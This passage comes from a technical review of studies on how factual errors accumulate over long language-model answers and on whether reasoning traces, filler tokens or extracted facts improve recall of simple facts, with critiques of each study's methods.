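Sampling at temperature 0.6 or 0.9 instead of decoding greedily barely changed the error rates. Asking the models to think step by step, which puts the explanation before the answer, cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4.

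### Planting errors in the context

Researchers can test more directly whether early errors cause later ones by inserting errors on purpose. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

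The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, though not of Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. All the turns are equally hard and the prompt supplies the numbers, so neither difficulty nor missing knowledge can explain the drop. But the task is arithmetic, and the models may just be continuing a pattern of wrong totals.

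Other studies place a wrong attempt at the same problem in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that models make structurally similar errors, even when the prompt labels the attempt as incorrect, and that the effect is weaker in frontier models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered difficult science questions, and over 75% of their wrong choices repeated the error in the context. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

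Most claims in a biography, by contrast, don't depend on one another. In *How Response Length Affects Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the first sentence of each, and had the model regenerate the rest. In their example, they changed the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. In the rest of the text, 91.2% of claims were true after a falsified opening, compared with 90.8% after the original one.

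This is good evidence that an arbitrary early error does little general damage. It doesn't rule out damage from more consequential errors, since little in an actor's career depends on being born a year later. Giving the subject the wrong profession would be a harder test.

### How much accuracy declines

In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured whether true claims in a text come before false ones. For each possible split of the text, they averaged the share of true claims before it and the share of false claims after it. The drift score is the highest of these averages, and a text whose true claims all come first scores 1.

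Biographies by Llama-2-70B had an average drift score of 0.78. Choosing the best split raises the score even when the order is random, so the researchers compared each text with shuffled versions of itself. The drift was statistically significant in just over 40% of the texts. Model size made little difference to the score. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.76, though a smaller share of its claims were true (35% compared with 45%).

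Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that accuracy declines faster over the course of an answer in larger models. The study covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, none of which reasoned before answering. Claude used web search to check the individual claims in most of the answers. Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic curve to the chance that a claim is false as a function of its position in the answer. The curve is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a false claim divided by the chance of a true one.

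The table shows results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. The end rates and the rise in points are calculated from the published start rates and relative rises.

| Model | False at start | False at end | Relative rise | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 72% | 13.9% | 9 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 57% | 48.5% | 19 | 0.75 |
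| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 49% | 86.6% | 23 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 42% | 96.6% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 34% | 82.1% | 15 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 28% | 152.8% | 17 | 1.14 |

The relative rise in error rate is 11 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, mostly because the largest model starts with so few errors. An increase of exactly 1 in log-odds would be a relative rise of 31% for a model that starts with a 63% error rate, but 128% for one that starts at 11.1%. Measured in percentage points, the rise peaks at 4 billion parameters. In log-odds, it grows with model size up to 4 billion parameters and changes little after that. The largest model also ends its answers with a lower error rate than the 1.7-billion-parameter model starts with.

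Chakrabarti's headline figure, a decline in accuracy that grows up to 39-fold with model size, comes from a set of biographies. Between the start and end of those answers, the share of false claims rose by 5.8% in relative terms for Qwen3-1.7B and by 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were already false at the start, so its relative rise could not exceed 11% even if every claim at the end were false.

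WildHallucinations, a set of subjects from real conversations with chatbots, gives stronger evidence that larger models decline faster. From the start to the end of an answer, the share of false claims rises by about 3, 22, 24, 37, 17 and 40 percentage points, in order from the smallest model to the largest. It goes from 45% to 85% for Qwen3-32B, and from 66% to 88% for Qwen3-1.7B. However, these figures come from only 48 subjects, and the rises don't increase steadily with model size. A simple explanation for them is that neither model has stored the details that come last in a long answer about an obscure subject.

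### Are the later details harder?

Results from Zhao and colleagues support this explanation. When they asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, the share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Text length alone wasn't the cause, since a 200-word passage about a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words about their early life came before it.

The number of details per topic did affect accuracy. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two, using the same topics in both conditions. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics. They attribute the difference to "facts exhaustion," in which the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones. In this report's terms, that is mainly an effect of stored knowledge.

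Chakrabarti's fit gives each answer its own baseline. This accounts for some subjects being harder than others, but not for details getting harder as an answer goes on. The same problem affects the evidence that false claims lead to more false claims. Chakrabarti counted how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one, using only answers that contained both kinds.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
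|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the difference stays at about 20 points, so the ratio rises with model size only because the base rate falls. Zhao and colleagues found much weaker clustering in GPT-4o, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and almost none between claims further apart.

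Errors can also cluster without one causing another. For example, an answer might contain ten claims that don't affect each other, where the first five each have a 10% chance of being false and the last five each have a 60% chance. Across the nine neighbouring pairs, the expected share of false claims is 53% after a false claim and 30% after a true one. The ratio is 1.74, about the same as for Qwen3-8B.

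The clustering also persists under greedy decoding. On a smaller set of 32 prompts, the ratio for Qwen3-8B was 1.66 with greedy decoding and 1.80 at temperature 1, while the three smaller models had higher ratios with greedy decoding than at temperature 1. Unlucky sampling therefore can't be the main cause of the clustering, but harder details could be.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about each late detail in a new session, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the model then answers correctly, the detail was not too obscure for it, and something in the long answer caused the error.

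### Bias and risk

Chakrabarti's explanation of the decline relies on comparing the model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For each candidate token x, the disagreement between the two is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O the stronger model's. Let μ be the average of δ when tokens are drawn from the model. This average is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The variance of δ is the average of (δ − μ)², and multiplying out the square gives

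variance = average of δ² − 2μ × μ + μ² = average of δ² − μ²

Therefore

average of δ² = μ² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls μ² the squared bias and calls the variance the "risk". For example, in an invented biography of someone born in Leeds, the next word is the birthplace.

| Next word | Model | Stronger model | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| York | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.81 |
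| Hull | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

Here μ is 0.22, and the squared bias of 0.05 and the risk of 0.49 add up to 0.54. The models disagree little on average because their disagreements about York and Hull partly cancel out, but those disagreements still contribute to the risk.

The split into squared bias and risk holds for any two probability distributions and doesn't depend on facts, so two models that know the same things but prefer different wording will also have a high risk. Chakrabarti found that risk made up 31% of the average squared disagreement in Qwen3-1.7B and 49% in Qwen3-14B. Both parts were smaller in the larger model, but squared bias fell by a larger proportion.

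The argument is that sampling a falsehood leaves the model confident while the risk stays high, which leads to the next falsehood. The model's entropy and the risk both jump when the first false claim begins. The jump in entropy halves within one token, but the jump in the square root of the risk takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve.

However, risk and entropy both soon return to nearly their earlier levels. In Qwen3-8B, the square root of the risk rises from 0.75 to 1.51 and then settles at 0.82, while entropy rises from 0.57 to 1.39 and then settles at 0.63. In all four models measured, entropy settles proportionally further above its earlier level than the square root of the risk does. The extra risk could affect a claim that follows within a few words, but it is unlikely to explain a decline over hundreds of words.

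### When the samples agree

Many methods for detecting false answers depend on the model's own uncertainty. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, a program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k, summed over the groups

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If 17 of 20 answers give Yangon as the capital of Myanmar and three give Naypyidaw, the score is 0.42. If all 20 give Yangon, it is 0, and the false answer looks as reliable as a true one.

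This blind spot varies a lot between tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that all samples agreed in meaning for 39% of false answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% on a set of financial summaries. Token probabilities still gave some sign of error in most of the datasets. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), LLaMA3-8B gave the same output ten times for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat common misconceptions.

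Chakrabarti concludes that a model's own signals of uncertainty weaken after it makes an error in a long answer, which makes the errors that follow harder to detect. For each false claim, a program checked whether 25 other answers to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither, and computed the entropy of those three shares. The entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167.

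But the 25 other answers start from the prompt, so most of them probably don't contain the earlier error. Their agreement can't measure how confident the model is after making it. The fall could instead come from obscure details. If 24 of the 25 answers never mention a detail and one contradicts it, the entropy is 0.17, even though the model may be very unsure about it. Sampling new continuations from just after the first false claim would measure the effect that Chakrabarti describes.

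### Reducing risk with a stronger model's help

Chakrabarti also tested whether reducing the risk prevents false claims. The stronger model ran alongside the smaller one. Wherever the smaller model gave an unusually low probability to the stronger model's favourite token, a program changed the probabilities for two tokens at or just after that point:

new probability ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

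The λ term suppresses tokens whose δ is far above or below the average. The program chooses ν to keep the average of δ at μ.

In six models, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. In Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed about as long and contained nearly as many claims. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, settings meant to increase the risk brought no improvement, so disturbing the text was not enough by itself to reduce the share of false claims.

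These are the best results from 12 settings for each model, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model, so the true effects are probably smaller. Chakrabarti presents these results as an upper limit.

Fixing the average of δ excludes only part of the stronger model's knowledge. In the birthplace example, halving the risk raises Leeds from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowers York from 0.20 to 0.09 and Hull to 0.11. York loses more than half its probability even though the stronger model rates it much higher than the smaller model does, so the method doesn't just copy the stronger model. The change would do harm if York were the right answer.

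But the stronger model still determines which tokens lose probability. It also determines where the intervention happens, which is wherever it gives high probability to a token that the smaller model gives low probability. At many of these places, the smaller model is probably about to make an error. The improvement is a path effect, but like the first-token cue, it uses information from outside the smaller model.

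The description "at fixed KL" is also misleading. The average of δ stays the same, but the divergence between the new distribution and the stronger model's rises from 0.22 to 0.32 in the example.

Simply lowering the sampling temperature might achieve much of the same improvement. In the example, Leeds has a probability of 0.82 at temperature 0.5 without a stronger model, slightly higher than with the intervention. Chakrabarti's models sampled at temperature 1, and Lee and colleagues had found fewer errors with less random decoding. Comparing the intervention with a lower temperature at the same positions would show how much the risk adjustment contributes.

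A further experiment changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that the risk between the claims causes the second error. But the experiment used only answers in which the second claim had been false, so resampling alone would make some of those claims true. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33 to 39% of the second errors, but 35% of all claims after a false one are true without it, and 50% are in answers that mix true and false claims, like those in the experiment. The selected claims may be harder than average, so the fair comparison would be to resample the same passages without adjusting the risk.

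## Reasoning before answering a simple factual question

Text that a model writes before its answer can also help. Many current models generate reasoning, called a trace, before they answer, and some let the user turn this off. Turning it on lengthens decoding without changing the model's weights.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used this switch in *Thinking to Recall*. With reasoning on, models correctly answered simple questions that they practically never got right with it off. The researchers attribute this to the extra computation and to related facts that the model writes down while reasoning. Their experiments support both explanations, but some of the recovered answers may be good inferences rather than recalled facts. Their evidence that false facts in a reasoning trace cause wrong answers is weaker than the raw figures suggest.

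### Nothing to work out

In a mathematics problem, each written step builds on the one before. A question such as "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps. If the weights link the book to its author, one would expect the model to name the author at once. If they don't, writing more text shouldn't help, because the model receives no outside information.

Yet reasoning does help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared three open models with and without it. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

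| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off by forcing an empty trace. Models that normally reason may do badly with an empty trace because it is unfamiliar, which would exaggerate the gains from reasoning.

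### Which answers are within reach

Higher accuracy on one attempt could mean only that a model has become more reliable on questions it already sometimes got right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take two questions, A and B, and two ways in which reasoning might help. The last two columns average over both questions.

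| | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 52% |
| More reliable on A | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 52% |
| B comes within reach | 50% | 5% | 28% | 96% |

Greater reliability on A nearly doubles pass@1 but leaves pass@50 where it was. Bringing B within reach hardly affects pass@1 and almost doubles pass@50.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and on the same four EntityQuestions relations as *Inside-Out*, such as spouses and authors. Reasoning consistently raised pass@k, and the gains remained substantial at large k. Earlier comparisons in mathematics and programming usually found gains at small k that faded as k grew, but they compared a base model with a version trained further to reason.

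If reasoning worked by breaking a question into steps, the more complex questions should have gained more from it than the simpler ones, but they did not.

A high pass@k can also come from varied guessing. If a question asks for a year and has 30 plausible answers, 50 random guesses will include the right one 82% of the time. This is much less of a problem for the questions from EntityQuestions.

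The sampling settings also affect which answers a model can produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 in both modes. If the right first token falls outside that nucleus, it can't appear in any number of samples, so an answer may be unreachable partly because of the decoding rule. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers followed the official recommendations of p = 0.95 with reasoning and 0.8 without. The runs without reasoning therefore excluded more of the improbable tokens, which could account for some of Qwen's gain at large k.

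### "Let me think", many times over

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of a reasoning trace matters by replacing it with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to about the length of the original. With this filler, accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

The reasoning mode might help by itself, whatever the trace contains, perhaps because developers train it more heavily on getting answers right. As a control, the researchers put the sentence in the trace only once. This keeps the mode but takes away nearly all the extra tokens, so a difference between one repetition and many must come from the length. Asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the right year, 2018, after its own trace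 and after the long filler, but not after the single sentence. (An error of one year is not much of a test, since a small disturbance could tip the model either way.)

The repeated filler sentence seems to account for much of the gain on single answers. In a separate comparison on slightly fewer questions, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those scores are comparable with the filler results, the filler recovers about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. It may recover less of the gain in pass@k at large k, which depends on answers that a model rarely gives.

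Meaningless text can help because every token position has its own pass through the layers. Filler positions can attend to the question and compute results that later positions can use. But each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so fixed filler allows more parallel computation without adding sequential steps. Text that the model generates does add sequential steps, because each token chosen after the last layer becomes the input to the first layer at the next position.

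Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of models during this kind of computation. They gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler between the question and the answer. With 100 to 500 filler items, accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences scored about 10 points lower. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because those tokens can't attend to text that comes after them.

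The logit lens showed the retrieved facts at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data at those positions from one question into a second question that had the same number to add but a different fact. When the model answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among its candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This shows that the model uses what it computes at the filler positions.

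However, these tasks require arithmetic as well as recall. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were still readable at the filler positions and only the sum was missing. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* also uses chained questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to someone's age at death. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions. Gekhman and colleagues studied something closer to pure recall but did not trace where in the network the answer emerged.

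Adding filler helps only up to a point. In *Thinking to Recall*, accuracy declined beyond about 2,000 tokens, and Brauer and colleagues also saw the benefit level off and then shrink at great lengths. Real reasoning has a similar limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned. At its highest setting, o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points, and across models like it, most of the new errors were on questions they had previously declined to answer. Switching reasoning on can still improve accuracy, because these results compare shorter traces with longer ones, and Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still beat none.

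### Supplying only the facts

Traces often contain facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether these facts help beyond the computation that goes into writing them. They prepared a list of facts from each trace in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted complete statements of fact, leaving out plans, interpretations of the question and isolated names.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any statement that only repeated the question.
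3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that linked the answer to the question. It did this once for the gold answer and once for the answer the model had given, since these can differ.

They then supplied the list of facts in two ways, either in place of the trace with reasoning on, or as added context in the prompt with reasoning off. Each version had a control with meaningless text of similar length. Performance was considerably better with the facts than with the filler in both cases, and the facts gave better results with reasoning on than off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list recovered the whole benefit of reasoning with far less computation, but on SimpleQA-Verified it recovered only part of the benefit.

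The two mechanisms seem to overlap, since a long run of filler also restored most of the single-answer gain on EntityQuestions. A short list of facts may lead the model to the same answer with fewer tokens.

Step 3 leaves in statements that mention the answer in another context. If the question is who wrote a novel by Margaret Ellery, and the list mentions her as a friend of another writer, the model only needs to recognise her name. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer. The list then helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

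Even a strictly filtered list of facts can hint at the answer. The model wrote the facts while working towards a particular answer, so they may be skewed towards it, for example by including many about Victorian fiction. Supplying true facts about the same subject from an encyclopedia would show whether any related facts help, or only the ones the model chose.

Other methods also have a model write down what it knows before answering. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add facts to a short list of retrieved ones, then gave the longer list to a separate copy whose weights stayed fixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the copy's accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 24.4% to 31.3%, but the gains on three sets of simpler questions were only 0.8 to 2.4 points. They compared this with RECITE, an older method that prompts a model to recite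 relevant passages before it answers. RECITE did better on the simpler questions, gaining 6.1 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA, and required no training. But a recited passage may contain the answer, so these gains are weaker evidence for priming than the filtered lists.

### False facts along the way

A model can also get the intermediate facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues generated 100 traces per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact by web search. They dropped traces that contained no facts or contained facts the checker could not settle. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

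On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

The labels are probably good but not perfect. The researchers checked 20 by hand and found no mistakes, but the error rate could still be over 10%. The checker also had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it could have marked obscure but true facts as incorrect. Such facts are more likely to appear in traces on obscure subjects.

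Hard questions could explain the raw gap by producing both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated traces within the same question, using questions that had at least 10 of each and leaving out those where the answers were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy after hallucinated traces against its accuracy after clean ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they take a slope below 1 to show that false facts go with wrong answers even when difficulty is held constant.

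However, chance alone can push such a slope below 1, because an accuracy measured on 10 traces is noisy, and noise in the horizontal variable flattens an ordinary fitted line. If the true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each clean accuracy were measured on 10 traces, the expected slope would be 0.83 even if false facts made no difference. With 30 traces it would be 0.94. Averaging the differences in accuracy within questions would avoid this problem.

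A simulation in the same paper comes close to providing that average. For each question, the researchers calculated how often answers drawn only from certain traces would be right.

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those containing facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those containing only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Every row covers the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. Limiting the traces with facts to those with only correct facts adds 1.1 and 1.4 points. If half the traces with facts contained a false one, the average gap between clean and hallucinated traces on the same question would be 2 to 3 points. The raw gaps were 15 and 39 points, so most of each gap probably reflects differences in question difficulty.

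A program would need a search engine to keep only the correct facts, and with a search engine it could often look up the answer directly. Preferring traces that contain any facts, correct or not, requires no outside information and accounts for more than half of the total gain on both sets.

The false facts may not cause the small gap that remains. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of errors in reasoning models, point out that in such evidence, researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them. Other properties of a trace, such as the model's confidence, could produce both the false fact and the wrong answer. For example, an unsure model may write a longer trace, which has more room for a false statement.

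The wrong answer may also come before the false facts that support it. Zhao and colleagues describe a trace in which GPT-OSS-20B suggests that someone received an honour "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details and ends up fairly sure of the date. In that model's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low reasoning effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Step 3 of the extraction removes the statement of the answer but leaves in the invented support, which would then count as a false fact that preceded the error.

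Researchers could test whether false facts in a reasoning trace cause wrong answers by planting errors, as in the studies of snowballing. They could change one true fact in an error-free trace to a false one, let the model answer, and compare the results with those for an equally long edit that keeps the fact true.

### Recall or a good inference

Related facts may help a model recall a stored answer or infer the answer instead. For example, a model might infer that Oasis probably first played in Manchester because the band comes from there. In an appendix to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues compare three explanations for the benefit of reasoning: more varied answers, inference from other facts, and better access to the stored fact.

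Reasoning might help by making a model's guesses more varied. Researchers tested this explanation by measuring how consistently models answered across eight samples. More varied answers should raise the number of questions that a model gets right at least once, but not the number that it gets right almost every time. Both numbers rose in models trained to reason, but in three Gemma 3 models without such training, the first rose and the second fell. The Gemma models' gains may therefore come largely from more varied guesses.

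Consistent answers don't show whether a model recalled a fact or inferred it, though, because a model that always reasons from Manchester to the city's best-known small club will also give the same answer. The researchers favor recall as the explanation because the questions need no deduction and because the recovery rate is higher for stored facts. But a model that can complete a passage about Oasis probably knows more about Manchester's clubs, which would also help it infer the answer.

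Information theory limits what reasoning can do in either case. Zhao and colleagues prove that a model's final answer can't carry more information about the truth than its weights already do, however long it reasons. They model facts as arbitrary, meaning that the right answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates and that other facts give no clue to it. If the weights hold no information about such a fact, then

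chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − log 2 ÷ log m

With 1,000 candidates, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time. For an arbitrary fact, a large gain from reasoning would therefore show that the weights store something about that fact. But real facts are seldom completely arbitrary. A record label tends to sign artists who play one kind of music, and an author's other books make some titles more likely than others.

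The main example of priming in *Thinking to Recall* shows how hard it can be to tell recall from inference. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt contained the list without the statement about the tenth king. When meaningless text of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped the model recall who came next, but it also ruled out the nine earlier kings, including the one it had wrongly chosen. Finding the tenth item in a sequence also takes some counting, so the question requires slightly more than recall.

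A better test would use questions on which the related facts are misleading, such as where a Manchester band played its first show if that show was in Leeds. Reasoning will lower a model's accuracy on such questions if the model infers the location from the band's origins, but should still raise it if the model recalls the stored fact.
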